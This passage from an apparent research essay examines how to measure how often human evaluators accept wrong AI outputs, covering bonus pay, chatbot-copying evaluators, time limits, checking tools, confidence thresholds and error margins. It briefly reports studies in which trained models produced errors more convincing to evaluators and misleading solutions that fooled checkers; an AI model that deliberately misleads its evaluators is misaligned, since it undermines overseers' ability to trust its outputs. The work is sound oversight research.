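| Beck and colleagues | Checking emissions figures | £0.75 for the top 10%, on a base of £1.95 | No consistent effect |
| Johnson | Diagnosis with AI suggestions | Up to £4.50 instead of £1.50, on a base of £5 | More wrong suggestions accepted |

The size of the bonus explains some of the disagreement. When Ho and colleagues varied it, \$0.05 made little difference, while each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. They think Shaw and colleagues saw little effect because the bonus was only a tenth of the base pay. The bonus in the emissions experiment was even smaller relative to base pay, since a participant with a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75 could expect 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the base pay. Beck and colleagues acknowledge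 that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

The same \$1 bonus improved proofreading but not transcription, so the size of the bonus can't explain the difference. Ho and colleagues propose that a bonus makes people try harder, which only helps if trying harder improves the result. To test this, they compared the time spent with the quality of the work among workers without a bonus. In the proofreading task, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. There was a similar relationship for the images, but none for transcription, where listening again doesn't help someone who can't make out the accent.

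By this test, a bonus should not have helped much in the emissions experiment either, because the time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r below 0.04). They spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they judged wrongly. Wrong values did not slow them down (54 seconds, compared with 55 for correct ones). They were slower at the start, spending 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others.

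However, Beck and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by total time. In their regression, the slower groups were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong values, though they also rejected more correct ones. This pattern might not show up in a simple correlation if a few people left the task open while doing something else. It is therefore unclear whether more effort would have helped, and the bonus was probably too small to show whether it would.

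The mazes are a better test, because anyone willing to trace the path can check whether the AI's exit is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every participant one block of mazes with the low bonus and one with the high bonus. The high bonus lowered acceptance of wrong suggestions by 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). The unit is probably log-odds, since another difference in the same analysis is 2.47, and two proportions can't differ by more than 1. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the low bonus. For example, the false acceptance rate might be 52% with the low bonus and 30% with the high bonus.

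Highlighting the AI's suggested path on the maze produced the difference of 2.47, so making errors easier to spot had a larger effect than paying fifty times as much. In an earlier experiment, the display also marked where the AI's path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Pay therefore seems to matter most for errors that are moderately hard to spot, since people catch obvious ones regardless of pay and can't catch some others however hard they try.

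Johnson's result doesn't fit this account so easily. Participants with higher stakes took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions. The bonus didn't reward them for following the AI. The AI was right in 28 of the 40 cases, so always following it would have given 70% accuracy. That would have earned nothing in the high-stakes group, where payment started at 75%, but part of the bonus in the low-stakes group, where it started at 60%.

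Besides pay, the experiment changed the accuracy required for the full bonus (90% for the high-stakes group, 75% for the other) and how the disease was described (life-threatening for the high-stakes group, mild for the other). Fear of missing a fatal disease could have made participants more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis of illness. Johnson suggests that participants who couldn't verify their own judgment under pressure may have left the responsibility to the AI.

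Johnson's abstract also states that participants deferred more to wrong suggestions the longer they took. The estimates give weaker support for this. When participants had been right at first and the AI was wrong, those who took longer were more likely to keep their correct judgment if the stakes were low. If the stakes were high, taking longer made almost no estimated difference. The two groups had only 24 and 28 people, so the experiment is a reason to be cautious about high stakes but only weak evidence that they do harm.

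Higher pay can also work by changing how often people consult the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could ask for AI advice that was often wrong. When money was at stake, they asked for it less often and gave more correct answers. But access to the advice lowered their accuracy whether or not money was at stake. People who check AI outputs can't avoid the AI this way, because they have to judge its answer.

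*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly explored how payment works when people have AI advice, but together the experiments partly support Ho and colleagues' explanation. A bonus won't help if more effort can't expose the error, but the bonus also has to be large enough to notice, and the evaluator has to put the effort into checking the output. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better. In a study of false acceptance, the experimenter should analyze wrong and correct outputs separately, because slower evaluators may reject more of both.

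Paying evaluators a bonus for each error they catch gives them a reason to reject more outputs, which lowers false acceptance even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Paying for agreement with other evaluators is riskier, because an evaluator who spots a persuasive wrong answer may expect most others to approve it, and would then earn more by approving it too. However, according to Ho and colleagues, a penalty for disagreeing with other workers was the only performance-based scheme that clearly helped in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues.

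### Evaluators who ask an AI system

Some evaluators may give the output to a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. Paying for accuracy can encourage this. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI fact-checker matched the gold label for 87.7% of sentences, while the average human rater matched it for 75.1%. A rater with access to such a system could therefore have earned more by copying its answers.

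The effect on the false acceptance rate depends on the chatbot. If a share s of evaluators copy its verdicts, then

measured rate = (1 − s) × people's rate + s × chatbot's rate

Suppose, as another invented example, that 30% of evaluators have a chatbot judge the outputs for them, and that the rest accept 50% of wrong outputs. If the chatbot accepts 20% of wrong outputs, the measured rate is 41%. If it accepts 80%, perhaps because it resembles the model that wrote the outputs, the measured rate is 59%. Evaluators who used the same chatbot would also agree with each other, which could make their verdicts look reliable.

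The available estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) gives an estimate of about 30% for another summarisation task. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced the share by about half.

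There seem to be no newer estimates, and none for judging tasks. The share could be higher today because more people use chatbots, or lower for judging tasks because clicking "correct" takes less effort than writing a summary.

Chatbot use is also harder to detect when evaluators only give verdicts. A verdict contains no text for a classifier to examine, and entering it takes one click whether or not a chatbot supplied it. Researchers who ask for written reasons can look for machine-written text, as Wen and colleagues did when they excluded evaluations that resembled ChatGPT's. They can also collect verdicts from popular chatbots and check whether an evaluator makes the same mistakes as one of them far more often than other people do. Such a match doesn't prove that the evaluator used a chatbot, because people and chatbots can wrongly accept the same persuasive answer. But researchers can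 use it to see how much the false acceptance rate changes when they leave out the suspicious evaluators.

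## Time limits and checking tools

All evaluators need time to find errors, no matter how researchers pay them. Someone with one minute to check a long proof will approve flaws they would catch in an hour. Tools such as the source text or a search engine also change which errors people can find and how quickly they find them. A false acceptance rate therefore applies only to the time limit and tools the evaluators had.

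### A simple model of checking

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose evaluators approve every output in which they have found no error. They can never find a fifth of the errors, perhaps because they lack the knowledge. They find the others at a constant rate, after five minutes on average. With a limit of t minutes,

false acceptance = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−t/5)

The rate is about 86% at one minute, 64% at three and 31% at ten. It never falls below 20%, however long people have.

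The rates also depend on what people do when time runs out. If people tossed a coin whenever they had found no error, the three rates would halve to 43%, 32% and 15%, but people would also reject half of the correct outputs.

Longer outputs take longer to check. If one model's errors take five minutes to find on average and another's take ten, people with a three-minute limit will accept 64% of the first model's errors and 79% of the second's. Without a limit, they would accept 20% of the errors from either model. Using the same short limit for both can therefore make a wordy model look more deceptive than a concise one.

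The short time limit and lack of checking tools are a concern with an influential experiment at OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers, and another to write solutions that a smaller model could check. To compare the results, 75 contractors judged solutions in 45 seconds each, without notes, a calculator or the internet. They guessed if time ran out. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments, balanced between correct and incorrect solutions.

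Contractors judged the first model's solutions less accurately as its training went on. They judged the second model's solutions about as well at the end of training as before it, although that model now solved more problems. But the first model had also begun to write longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors worked under only one time limit, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy more time would have restored.

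An earlier pilot allowed one minute, but over a month its ten contractors saw solutions from earlier stages of training before those from later stages. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may therefore have affected the verdicts. Their finding that people became worse at judging deliberately misleading solutions comes only from this pilot.

### Why time spent is a poor guide

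Researchers often record how long each verdict took and check whether slower verdicts are more accurate. This comparison doesn't show whether more time would help, because evaluators choose how long to spend. Careful people take longer and do better, but people also take longer on difficult outputs and make more mistakes on them. The two effects can cancel out, which may be why Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy.

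Suppose evaluators judge 90% of easy outputs correctly after one minute on each, and 60% of hard outputs correctly after four minutes on each. The slower judgments are less accurate, but a fifth minute might still raise accuracy on the hard outputs from 60% to 70%.

People may also spend the time on something other than checking. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow an AI's predictions more often, largely because they followed more of the wrong ones. Participants who received the most persuasive explanations took the longest.

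Researchers can isolate the effect of a time limit by assigning it at random. If chance decides who gets one minute and who gets five, the two groups will contain similar people judging similar outputs, so any systematic difference between their verdicts comes from the limit.

### Experiments that varied the time

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants saw ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They practised on 15 cases and then judged 36 more in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. The order of the time limits was random. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

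People accepted 52% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25 seconds. In a linear fit, the acceptance rate fell by about one percentage point per extra second (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8). Each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

Unlike with the planted errors, extra time made little visible difference with the AI's natural errors. The AI's displayed predictions were right in 21 of the 36 cases, which leaves seven natural errors besides the eight planted ones. At every limit, people disagreed with only about 10% of the 28 unaltered predictions, or roughly three per person. Even if all three disagreements fell on natural errors, people accepted about four of the seven on average. Some students pass or fail contrary to everything in their record, so checking would not reveal the AI's mistake. These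 cases resemble the errors in the model that nobody can find.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people solve logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. In the main experiment, with 316 participants, half of the groups saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could continue after it reached zero. Some groups saw the AI's advice immediately, and others saw it only after giving a first answer.

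| When people saw the advice | Countdown | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or second-best advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | No | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| Immediately | Yes | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 44% | 76% |

When people saw the AI's advice immediately, the countdown raised the share of bad advice they followed by 18 points (p = 0.008). This share includes second-best medicines, which also treated the alien, so it isn't quite a false acceptance rate. Accuracy fell by only three points, but second-best answers earned half marks, and people who relied more on the AI probably followed more of its good advice too. A study that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the increase in how often people followed bad advice.

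Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who followed more bad advice were faster. Haste could cause this, but so could trust, since people who trust the AI have less reason to take their time. The strength of the link is also unclear. The paper reports a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008, which can't both be right for about 138 people.

Their first experiment shows why each person should work under only one time limit. In it, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. Those who saw the advice right away followed 56% of the bad advice with the countdown and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked under the countdown kept working fast after it was removed, so the blocks without it no longer showed how people behave when they have never been under time pressure.

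### Signs that a limit binds

A time limit affects the results if evaluators would give different verdicts with more time. One sign of this is that many evaluators use all their time, as the readers in the study by Wen and colleagues did when given three minutes.

Time spent on a case can mislead in both directions about whether a time limit constrained people. Rastogi and colleagues kept everyone on a case until its time ran out, so time on the page couldn't show how long people needed. They instead recorded when people last clicked an answer, and asked afterwards how often people had needed the full time. Of the 47 participants, 15 answered "frequently", 24 "occasionally" and 8 "rarely" or "never". A limit can also constrain people when most of them finish early. When advice was shown immediately, people with a 60-second countdown took 41 seconds on average, compared with 76 seconds for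 people without the countdown.

The better test is to give another group more time and see whether accuracy rises, measured separately for wrong and correct outputs. If people accept wrong outputs equally often with three minutes and with ten, three minutes is probably long enough for those outputs and evaluators. Some errors may still go unnoticed because these evaluators can't find them, however long they have.

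### What tools change

In the model, a tool can help by shortening the search or by exposing errors that people could never have found without it. The table compares a tool that halves the average search time with one that makes every error findable but leaves the average at five minutes.

| Time limit | No tool | Halves the search time | Makes every error findable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 86% | 74% | 82% |
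| 3 minutes | 64% | 44% | 55% |
| 10 minutes | 31% | 21% | 14% |
| No limit | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The first tool looks better with a three-minute limit, and the second looks better with a ten-minute one. An experiment that tests only one limit could therefore lead people to choose the wrong tool.

People can catch answers that misreport a source if they have the source text and look in the right place. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation. There was no time limit.

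The researchers report the approval rate and accuracy for each group. With 30% of the answers wrong, subtracting one from the other gives

false acceptance = (approval rate − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

| Support | Seconds per correct verdict | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

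The values in the two acceptance columns are derived by assuming that exactly 30% of the analysed answers were wrong. They imply a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 in every group, so the support mainly changed how readily people approved answers. People given only three paragraphs rejected more of both right and wrong answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that these people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't show whether they were right. Accuracy differed between the groups mostly on summaries and lists. It was similar with all three kinds of support on simple facts, such as where a study took place.

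The 60% figure may not apply to a model that is trying to find faults. Participants read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer. The result therefore shows what happens when people mistake a justification for a check. The AI sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway.

Web search exposes false claims that a public source contradicts, but it is less useful against bad reasoning from true facts. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, all raters could search online, so the study can't isolate the effect of search. Showing raters an AI fact-checker's search results and quotations made them more accurate at first, and did no harm where the fact-checker was wrong. Also showing its verdict, explanation and confidence made raters follow its mistakes.

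Search can also make people reject correct outputs. Jain and colleagues counted a rating of "unsupported" as a judgment that the sentence was inaccurate. If raters found no source for an obscure but true sentence, their rating could therefore count as a false rejection, even if they searched in good faith.

Running code exposes a bug only if the evaluator tries an input that triggers it. Three random tests will reveal a bug 88% of the time if it affects half of the inputs someone might try, but only 14% of the time if it affects 5% of them. Correct programs pass their tests, so running code should also lead evaluators to accept more of them, unless the evaluators are mistaken about the right output. Passing a few easy tests can also make people trust a wrong program. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run tests and still accepted many wrong programs.

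A second model's critique can expose errors that the evaluator lacks the knowledge or patience to find. It won't help if the second model makes the same mistake, and an unfounded objection can lead people to reject a correct answer. Jain and colleagues summarise work by McAleese and colleagues in which a code critic outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

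A second opinion may also help people accept right answers more than it helps them reject wrong ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Participants answered the questions themselves, so the study doesn't directly measure how often people accept wrong AI answers.

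In another condition, the model split each question into parts and passed the ones it had low confidence in to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but did not improve deception detection. Xu and colleagues think this is because the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

The critique probably has to contain something new. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge answers to mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification, a difference well within chance. In further tests with AI raters, rewording the justifications didn't help. It did help to rewrite them after comparing them with the model's other attempts at the same problem, because inconsistencies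 between the attempts pointed to errors. Zhu and colleagues did not test this method on people.

Having an AI assistant as well as extra time may not help people more than extra time alone. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with sufficient time evaluated relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than those with too little. But among those with sufficient time, participants who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The researchers advise caution because the effect was modest.

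### Measuring a curve

A study of false acceptance should use at least two time limits and add a sample of evaluators with no limit. One limit should match the time available to the people the study is meant to represent, and another should be several times longer. Researchers should assign each evaluator one limit at random and keep the outputs and tools the same. They can then publish curves of false and correct acceptance against time.

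The untimed sample is necessary because results from short time limits give little information about how many errors people would accept with unlimited time. Suppose people could eventually find every error, taking 6.5 minutes on average. They would accept 86% of errors at one minute and 63% at three, almost exactly as in the first model. But with unlimited time they would accept none, compared with 20% in that model. No study of realistic size could distinguish the two models using only the one- and three-minute results.

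The untimed evaluators should come from the same pool as the others, because specialists would show only what specialists can find. They also need a reason to keep checking. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants had no time limit, yet those with the full article averaged only 46 seconds per correct verdict. A fixed fee per output rewards stopping early, so hourly pay suits this group better.

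For each time limit, researchers should publish how many evaluators ran out of time and what they told evaluators to do in that case. If the study includes a checking tool, they should compare groups with and without it at every limit.

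## Recording confidence and computing the rate

Many studies ask evaluators how confident they are that an answer is correct, instead of asking for a plain "correct" or "incorrect". To turn these responses into a rate, the experimenter has to choose an acceptance threshold, which is the lowest confidence that counts as approval.

Suppose evaluators judge 100 wrong outputs and state how likely each one is to be correct. They answer 100% for 20 of the outputs, 75% for 30, 50% for 15, 25% for 20 and 0% for 15. If only answers of 100% count as approval, the false acceptance rate is 20%. If answers of 75% also count, the rate is 50%, and if answers of 50% ("unsure") count too, it is 65%. Wen and colleagues counted ratings above 50% as approval, which would give a rate of 50% in this example.

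The threshold can also change a comparison between two models. Wen and colleagues found that, after RLHF, evaluators rated more wrong answers at 100% on the reading task. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%. With a threshold of 100%, the 18-point rise for programs would probably have been much smaller, while the rise on the reading task would still have been visible.

A yes-or-no question still requires a confidence threshold, but each evaluator privately picks their own, so the experimenter can't tell whether "correct" meant "certainly" or "probably".

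Readers also need to know what the percentage refers to. The programming evaluators chose between labels such as "The code is wrong (75%)", where the percentage is the evaluator's confidence in the verdict. The same answer corresponds to a 25% probability that the program is correct.

### One curve for all thresholds

Researchers can publish results for every threshold instead of relying on one. This requires ratings of correct outputs too. Suppose the same evaluators also judge 100 correct outputs, and answer 100% for 40, 75% for 30, 50% for 12, 25% for 12 and 0% for 6.

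| Lowest rating that counts as approval | False acceptance | Correct acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% |
| 75% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 82% |
| 25% | 85% | 94% |

Plotting correct acceptance against false acceptance gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where evaluators approve nothing, and ends at the top right, where they approve everything. The curve follows the diagonal if evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and comes closer to the top left corner the better they can. In this example d′ is between 0.52 and 0.59 at every threshold, so evaluators discriminate about equally well at all four false acceptance rates. Readers can also use the curve to check whether two studies with different false acceptance rates differ only in their thresholds.

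The area under the curve (AUC) summarises discrimination in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUC in the example is 0.64, but it would be 0.53 if ties counted as zero, so how ties are counted matters on a five-step scale.

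A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low false acceptance rate. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes someone who is 100% confident in every correct response and 99% confident in every incorrect one. An evaluator who rated AI outputs this way would have an AUC of 1 but accept every wrong output at any threshold below 99%. A threshold such as "above 50%" therefore makes sense only if the ratings behave roughly like probabilities.

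### Paying for honest probabilities

Researchers can encourage people to state their real beliefs with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which an honest answer has the highest expected pay. One example is the quadratic rule. Let q be the stated probability that an output is correct, and let x be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator receives this share of the full bonus:

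1 − (x − q)²

If the evaluator really believes that the probability is p, the expected share is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the evaluator's answer, and it is zero when q equals p. An evaluator who is 60% sure can expect 76% of the bonus for reporting 60%, but only 60% of it for reporting 100%.

A simpler formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose the evaluator starts with a \$1 bonus and loses one cent for each percentage point between their stated confidence and the truth, which is either 0% or 100%. Someone who is 60% sure would expect to earn 52 cents by reporting 60% and 60 cents by reporting 100%.

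The quadratic rule also gives evaluators little incentive to be exact, because an answer that is 10 points off costs them only 1% of the bonus on average. On a five-step scale, the best answer is the step closest to the evaluator's belief. Someone who is 60% sure should therefore choose "50%", which counts as a rejection if approval requires more than 50%. The effective threshold is 62.5%, halfway between "50%" and "75%".

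A logarithmic rule punishes confident mistakes more heavily. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used one to score judges who answered questions about stories they hadn't read, relying on arguments and short quotations from people who had. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument. Before this deduction, a probability of 50% scored −1, 90% scored −0.15 and 10% scored −3.3. A judge who gave the right answer 0% would score minus infinity, so researchers can't pay this score out directly as money.

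Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and ranked them by average score. The judges' probabilities in debates were fairly accurate overall, but too extreme when the judges were most confident. A proper scoring rule encourages people to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong. Giving a prize to only the best scorers can undo this incentive, because someone who is behind may need to gamble on extreme probabilities to win.

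### What the programming bonus rewarded

In the study by Wen and colleagues, the bonus for judging programs was not a proper scoring rule. The table compares it with a quadratic rule that has the same highest and lowest payments.

| Evaluator's answer | Actual bonus if right | Actual bonus if wrong | Quadratic bonus if right | Quadratic bonus if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% sure of the verdict | \$9 | \$1 | \$9 | \$1 |
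| 75% sure of the verdict | \$4 | \$2 | \$8.50 | \$4.50 |
| Unsure | \$2 | \$2 | \$7 | \$7 |

Let p be the probability that the evaluator's verdict is right. The expected payments under the actual bonus are:

- Full confidence: 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- 75% confidence: 4p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- Unsure: 2

Claiming full confidence pays more on average than claiming 75% confidence whenever p, the probability that the chosen verdict is correct, is above one sixth. An evaluator can always choose the likelier of the two verdicts, so p never has to be below one half, and claiming full confidence always pays best on average. Someone with no idea whether a program works could expect \$5 for claiming certainty about either verdict, \$3 for claiming to be 75% sure and \$2 for admitting to being unsure.

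Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities, and explain that they wanted to discourage evaluators from choosing "unsure". That aim was reasonable, because under the quadratic bonus an evaluator could earn \$7 per program by answering "unsure" without reading anything, and only \$2 more by becoming certain. Under the actual bonus, a guess earned \$5 on average, and becoming certain added \$4.

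The ratings are still useful because the false acceptance rate depends much more on the verdict than on the evaluators' stated confidence. Evaluators earned more by choosing the verdict they thought was more likely to be correct, so the payments did not reward them for approving programs they believed were wrong.

The bonus may still have affected the rate by discouraging evaluators from answering "unsure", which counted as a rejection. If the 15 unsure evaluators in the invented example had guessed instead and split evenly between accepting and rejecting, false acceptance would have risen from 50% to 57.5%.

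The ratings probably also contain some information about which programs looked more convincing. Evaluators often chose 75%, even though someone who really was 75% sure would have earned \$3.50 more on average by reporting full confidence, which had an expected payment of \$7. They may have been answering honestly or avoiding the risk of the \$1 payment. Either way, a program rated 100% probably seemed sounder to them than one rated 75%.

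Comparing confidence ratings from before and after training is also informative, because the same bonus applied to both models. A shift in the ratings can show that the trained model's errors had become more convincing, although the size of the shift in percentage points means little. Comparing confidence between the two tasks is riskier, because people were paid for correct judgments on the reading task regardless of their confidence.

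### How far people's confidence departs from accuracy

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people's confidence in AI answers matched the answers' accuracy. They recruited US residents through Prolific and showed each person 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They received a flat fee of \$5 or \$8, regardless of accuracy.

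The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer, but did not show this number to participants. They compared it with people's estimates using the AUC and the expected calibration error. The calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. An error of 0.26 means an average gap of 26 percentage points.

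| Model and questions | People | Answers correct | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 41 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 39 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 42 | 63% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59. If their impressions follow the bell curves described earlier, this AUC means that people who accept 50% of wrong answers would accept about 63% of correct ones.

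On the multiple-choice questions, most of the calibration error came from overconfidence. The study design may have caused some of it, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which can make the answers less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have matched the average accuracy on the larger set but been 22 points too confident in the experiment.

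This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, where people's calibration error was largest, because the model was nearly as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%). But the questions were hard, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same "hard-easy effect" in language models, which were 88% confident on average and 79% accurate.

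A second experiment with 179 people varied the explanations. People were less confident when the model wrote that it wasn't sure, and more confident when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model only stated how sure it was. At a fixed confidence threshold, a model that writes longer explanations could have a higher false acceptance rate even if people were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

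Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgments where the two happened to match. This raised people's AUC to between 0.65 and 0.69. They chose the cut-offs for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence using the same data, which probably inflated the result. For GPT-3.5, however, the AUC averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, above the original 0.59.

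Feeling that they understand an answer can also mislead people. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. When participants found the full reasoning trace helpful, they approved 86.7% of answers, but only 55.8% of their verdicts were right. When they found it unhelpful, they approved 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. Participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

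It is also unclear whether people know when they are qualified to judge. Steyvers and colleagues found no reliable difference between people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and those who rated it lower. Palod and colleagues asked about each problem separately. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. Asking about each problem may therefore work better than asking about a whole topic, though the group who said they already knew the solution was small.

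*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews evidence that using a language model can improve people's work while making them worse at judging their own performance. If this also applies to evaluators with an AI assistant, researchers can't assume that confidence ratings mean the same thing with and without the assistant.

### Error margins

The usual 95% margin for a false acceptance rate p based on n judgments of wrong outputs is

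1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With 300 judgments and a rate of 50%, this gives 5.7 percentage points in either direction.

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but they seldom are, because some evaluators accept wrong outputs more readily than others. Suppose 30 evaluators each judge ten wrong outputs, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. If the average rate is 50%, the evaluators' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. The margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 1.38, to 7.8 points, so the 300 judgments give the same precision as about 158 independent ones.

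Recruiting more people reduces the margin of error more than asking the same people for more judgments. If ten evaluators judged 30 outputs each, the margin would be 11.2 points. With 30 evaluators, it would stay above 5.7 points even if each judged thousands of outputs.

The correlation may be higher for wrong outputs than for outputs in general. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared 21 judges who questioned a single adviser arguing for one answer. The judges' accuracy varied greatly when the adviser argued for the wrong answer and much less when the answer was right. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from the wrong outputs alone.

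Judgments of the same output are also related, because some errors fool far more people than others. If 10,000 people judge the same 20 wrong outputs, the study will measure the rate for those 20 precisely but give only a rough estimate for the model's other errors, since another 20 might be easier or harder to spot.

Let a be the number of judgments per evaluator, r the correlation between judgments by the same evaluator, b the number of judgments per output and s the correlation between judgments of the same output. Then

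margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (a − 1)r + (b − 1)s)]

Suppose the 300 judgments cover 20 wrong outputs, with 15 people judging each, and s is 0.2. The inner brackets then come to 1 + 0.9 + 2.8 = 4.7, and the margin is 12.3 points. If each judgment were about a different output, the margin would be 7.8 points. When wrong outputs with reliable gold labels are plentiful, showing many of them to a few people each is usually better.

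In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, each condition had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, but half of these concerned the same two answers. The published interval for the one-sided explanation matches a standard formula for 100 independent judgments. On average, a judgment shares its answer with about 12 others. A correlation of 0.1 between judgments of the same answer would widen the margin of error from about 9.5 to 14 percentage points, before allowing for differences between evaluators. Comparisons between conditions are less affected because every group saw the same two answers.

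In the study by Wen and colleagues, each of the ten evaluators of programs probably judged about ten of a model's wrong outputs. A correlation of 0.1 between verdicts from the same evaluator would widen the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to 13 or 14.

Researchers can account for these correlations without guessing them by using clustered standard errors, which allow for related judgments, or a regression with separate terms for evaluators and outputs. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, Miller showed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. That figure comes from automated tests of models, but the same problem arises with human judgments.

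### What to report

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Reuel and colleagues also note that long documentation forms have not caught on because they take too much work to complete. Studies of human judgment need different details, but the list should be short for the same reason:

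1. **Question and scale:** the exact wording, whether confidence refers to the output or the verdict, and how "unsure" counts.
2. **Threshold:** the lowest rating that counts as approval, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results.
3. **Counts:** the number of judgments at each confidence level, separately for wrong and correct outputs.
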